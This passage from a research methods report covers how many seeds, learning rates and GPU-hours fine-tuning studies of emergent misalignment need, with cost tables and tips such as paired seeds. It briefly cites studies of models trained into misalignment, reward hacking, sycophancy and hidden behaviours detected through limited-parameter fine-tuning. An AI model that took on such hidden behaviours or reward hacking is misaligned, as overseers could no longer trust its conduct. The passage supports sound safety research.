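Five seeds are enough to detect a difference of about twice the spread across seeds. That covers the strong effects of openly harmful data, but usually not an effect of 3 points. If one condition always stays near zero, as full fine-tuning on insecure code did, nearly all the variation comes from the other condition, and the number of seeds needed falls by almost half.

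Pilot runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If five seeds have a standard deviation of 3 points, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 1.8 to 8.6 points. A single seed gives no estimate, so readers can't calculate how surprising the 70B results are.

### When a seed or a setting changes the conclusion

In reinforcement learning, the seed can determine whether training works. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1B model on school mathematics, starting from checkpoints saved early in its pretraining. For one checkpoint, two runs with different seeds had almost identical rewards during training. On new problems, one model improved substantially, while the other barely improved with one attempt per problem and got worse with 32. They report the result from the better seed, where accuracy rose from about 2% to 18%. The training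 can achieve that gain, but someone paying for one run may not get it. The problem disappeared for checkpoints with at least 10 billion tokens of pretraining, so it may be rarer in finished open-weight models.

Running more seeds doesn't reveal a flaw that every run shares. *An Emergent Mirage* trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, risky advice misaligned the model again and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared. The paper reports no repeated seeds, but repeating the original experiment with five seeds would probably have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

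The number of trained parameters can also determine whether a method appears to work. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) look for a hidden behaviour by briefly training a model on open examples of it. If only part of the adapter can change, a model that already has the behaviour learns it faster than one that does not. Training 10% to 20% of the adapter clearly separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. When too little of the adapter was trained, neither the AuditBench models nor the original learned the behaviour, and when all of it was trained, the difference disappeared.

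Kane and colleagues used three to five seeds for the brief training, but only one to build their own five models with hidden behaviours and the matching controls. Their error bars therefore don't show whether the method would work as well on a second model built with the same hidden behaviour.

The learning schedule matters less. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests comparing conditions at equal training loss, so that a model doesn't look safer merely because it learned less.

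### The size of a sweep

The number of runs in a study is a product:

runs = conditions × learning rates × seeds × model sizes

Testing four conditions with five learning rates and five seeds takes 100 runs for one model size, or 200 for two. The table shows the cost of 100 runs at $3 per GPU-hour. Each supervised run uses 10 million tokens.

| 100 runs | 7B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations alone, at 40% utilization | $90 | $880 |
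| LoRA, including loading and testing | $300 | $1,800 |
| Full fine-tuning | $600 | $4,800 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,000-token answers | $6,000 | $52,500 |

The LoRA row assumes one GPU-hour per run at 7B and six GPU-hours at 70B. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports 20 to 75 minutes for models of 7B to 14B, and the sixfold increase is the ratio in Africa and Mani's study. The full fine-tuning estimates assume an hour per run, on two H100s at 7B and on two servers at 70B. The last row scales the cost of the earlier $60 run on an 8B model in proportion to parameter count, which is only a rough guide.

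At 70B, the 100 LoRA runs would together take about six days on four H100s. Full fine-tuning would cost nearly three times as much and take about four days on two servers. Few safety teams could afford to run the whole grid with reinforcement learning at that size.

### What studies have spent

Kane and colleagues' main set of experiments took 290.8 GPU-hours for 993 runs, an average of 18 minutes and 88 cents each. One comparison used ten models, eight shares of trainable parameters and three seeds, which multiply to 240 runs. Including model building and the tests on larger models, the reported experiments took about 541 GPU-hours.

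*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, using ten seeds in some conditions. The team paid $88.60 for 109 hours on rented RTX 4090s, including setup and follow-up experiments. *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes full sweeps of learning rates, schedules and LoRA ranks on small models, with each run taking 2 to 6 hours. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports about 10,000 experiments of just under an hour each.

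| Study | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* | 109 (RTX 4090) | $88.60 |
| Kane and colleagues | 541 | $1,620 |
| Africa and Mani | 1,000 to 2,000, estimated | $3,000 to $6,000 |
| *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* | 2,500 | $7,500 |
| *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* | 12,000 | $36,000 |

Only the first figure is an actual bill. The others use the $3 reference price, although some of the work ran on other GPUs.

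### Getting the same answer for less

The full grid of 100 runs repeats every learning rate with every seed, including rates that are clearly bad. A cheaper plan is to try the five rates once in each of the four conditions (20 runs), then train each condition at its best rate with five new seeds (20 more runs). That reduces the cost of the 70B LoRA runs from $1,800 to $720. The second stage needs new seeds because the best result in the first stage may have been luck.

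The first stage can also use a smaller model. Chen and colleagues derive that the best learning rate for standard LoRA is inversely proportional to the square root of the model's width. For their version with a random B matrix, it is inversely proportional to the width itself. Llama 70B is twice as wide as Llama 8B, so a rate tuned on the 8B model should fall by about 30% for standard LoRA and by half for the random-B version. If the software doesn't divide the adapter's output by the rank, standard LoRA also needs half the learning rate when the rank is four times as high. The theory considers one layer and a simplified optimizer, so it makes sense to also test a rate on either side of the prediction.

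A small model is useful for choosing settings and finding bugs, but it can't replace the large one in the final comparison. Insecure code had almost no effect on Drake and Eberstadt's 7B and 14B models. In Africa and Mani's study, the effect on reward hacking reversed at 70B.

Pairing seeds costs nothing. Both conditions use the same seed, and the analysis looks at the difference within each pair. If ρ is the correlation between the paired results, the variance of that difference is:

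2σ²(1 − ρ)

Pairing runs whose results have a correlation of 0.5 roughly halves the number of seeds needed. The benefit depends on how much randomness the two conditions share. Two LoRA runs can start from the same adapter and see their examples in the same order, while LoRA and full fine-tuning can share only the order. Africa and Mani paired their methods with the control by model and seed. One method raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the control over 20 pairs (p = 0.042), which implies the differences still had a standard deviation of about 15 points. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 7.2-point effect would require about 36 pairs.

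Every condition also needs the same amount of tuning. If five learning rates work equally well and their scores differ only by chance, the best of the five will on average score 1.16 standard deviations above the true value. With a standard deviation of 3 points, a method tuned over five rates would on average appear 3.5 points better than an identical method tested at one. Each method should get the same number of rates, centred on a sensible value for that method, which for LoRA is about ten times the full fine-tuning rate. The researcher should choose the best learning rate by how well the model learned the training task, because choosing it by the misalignment rate would select for the effect the experiment is meant to measure.
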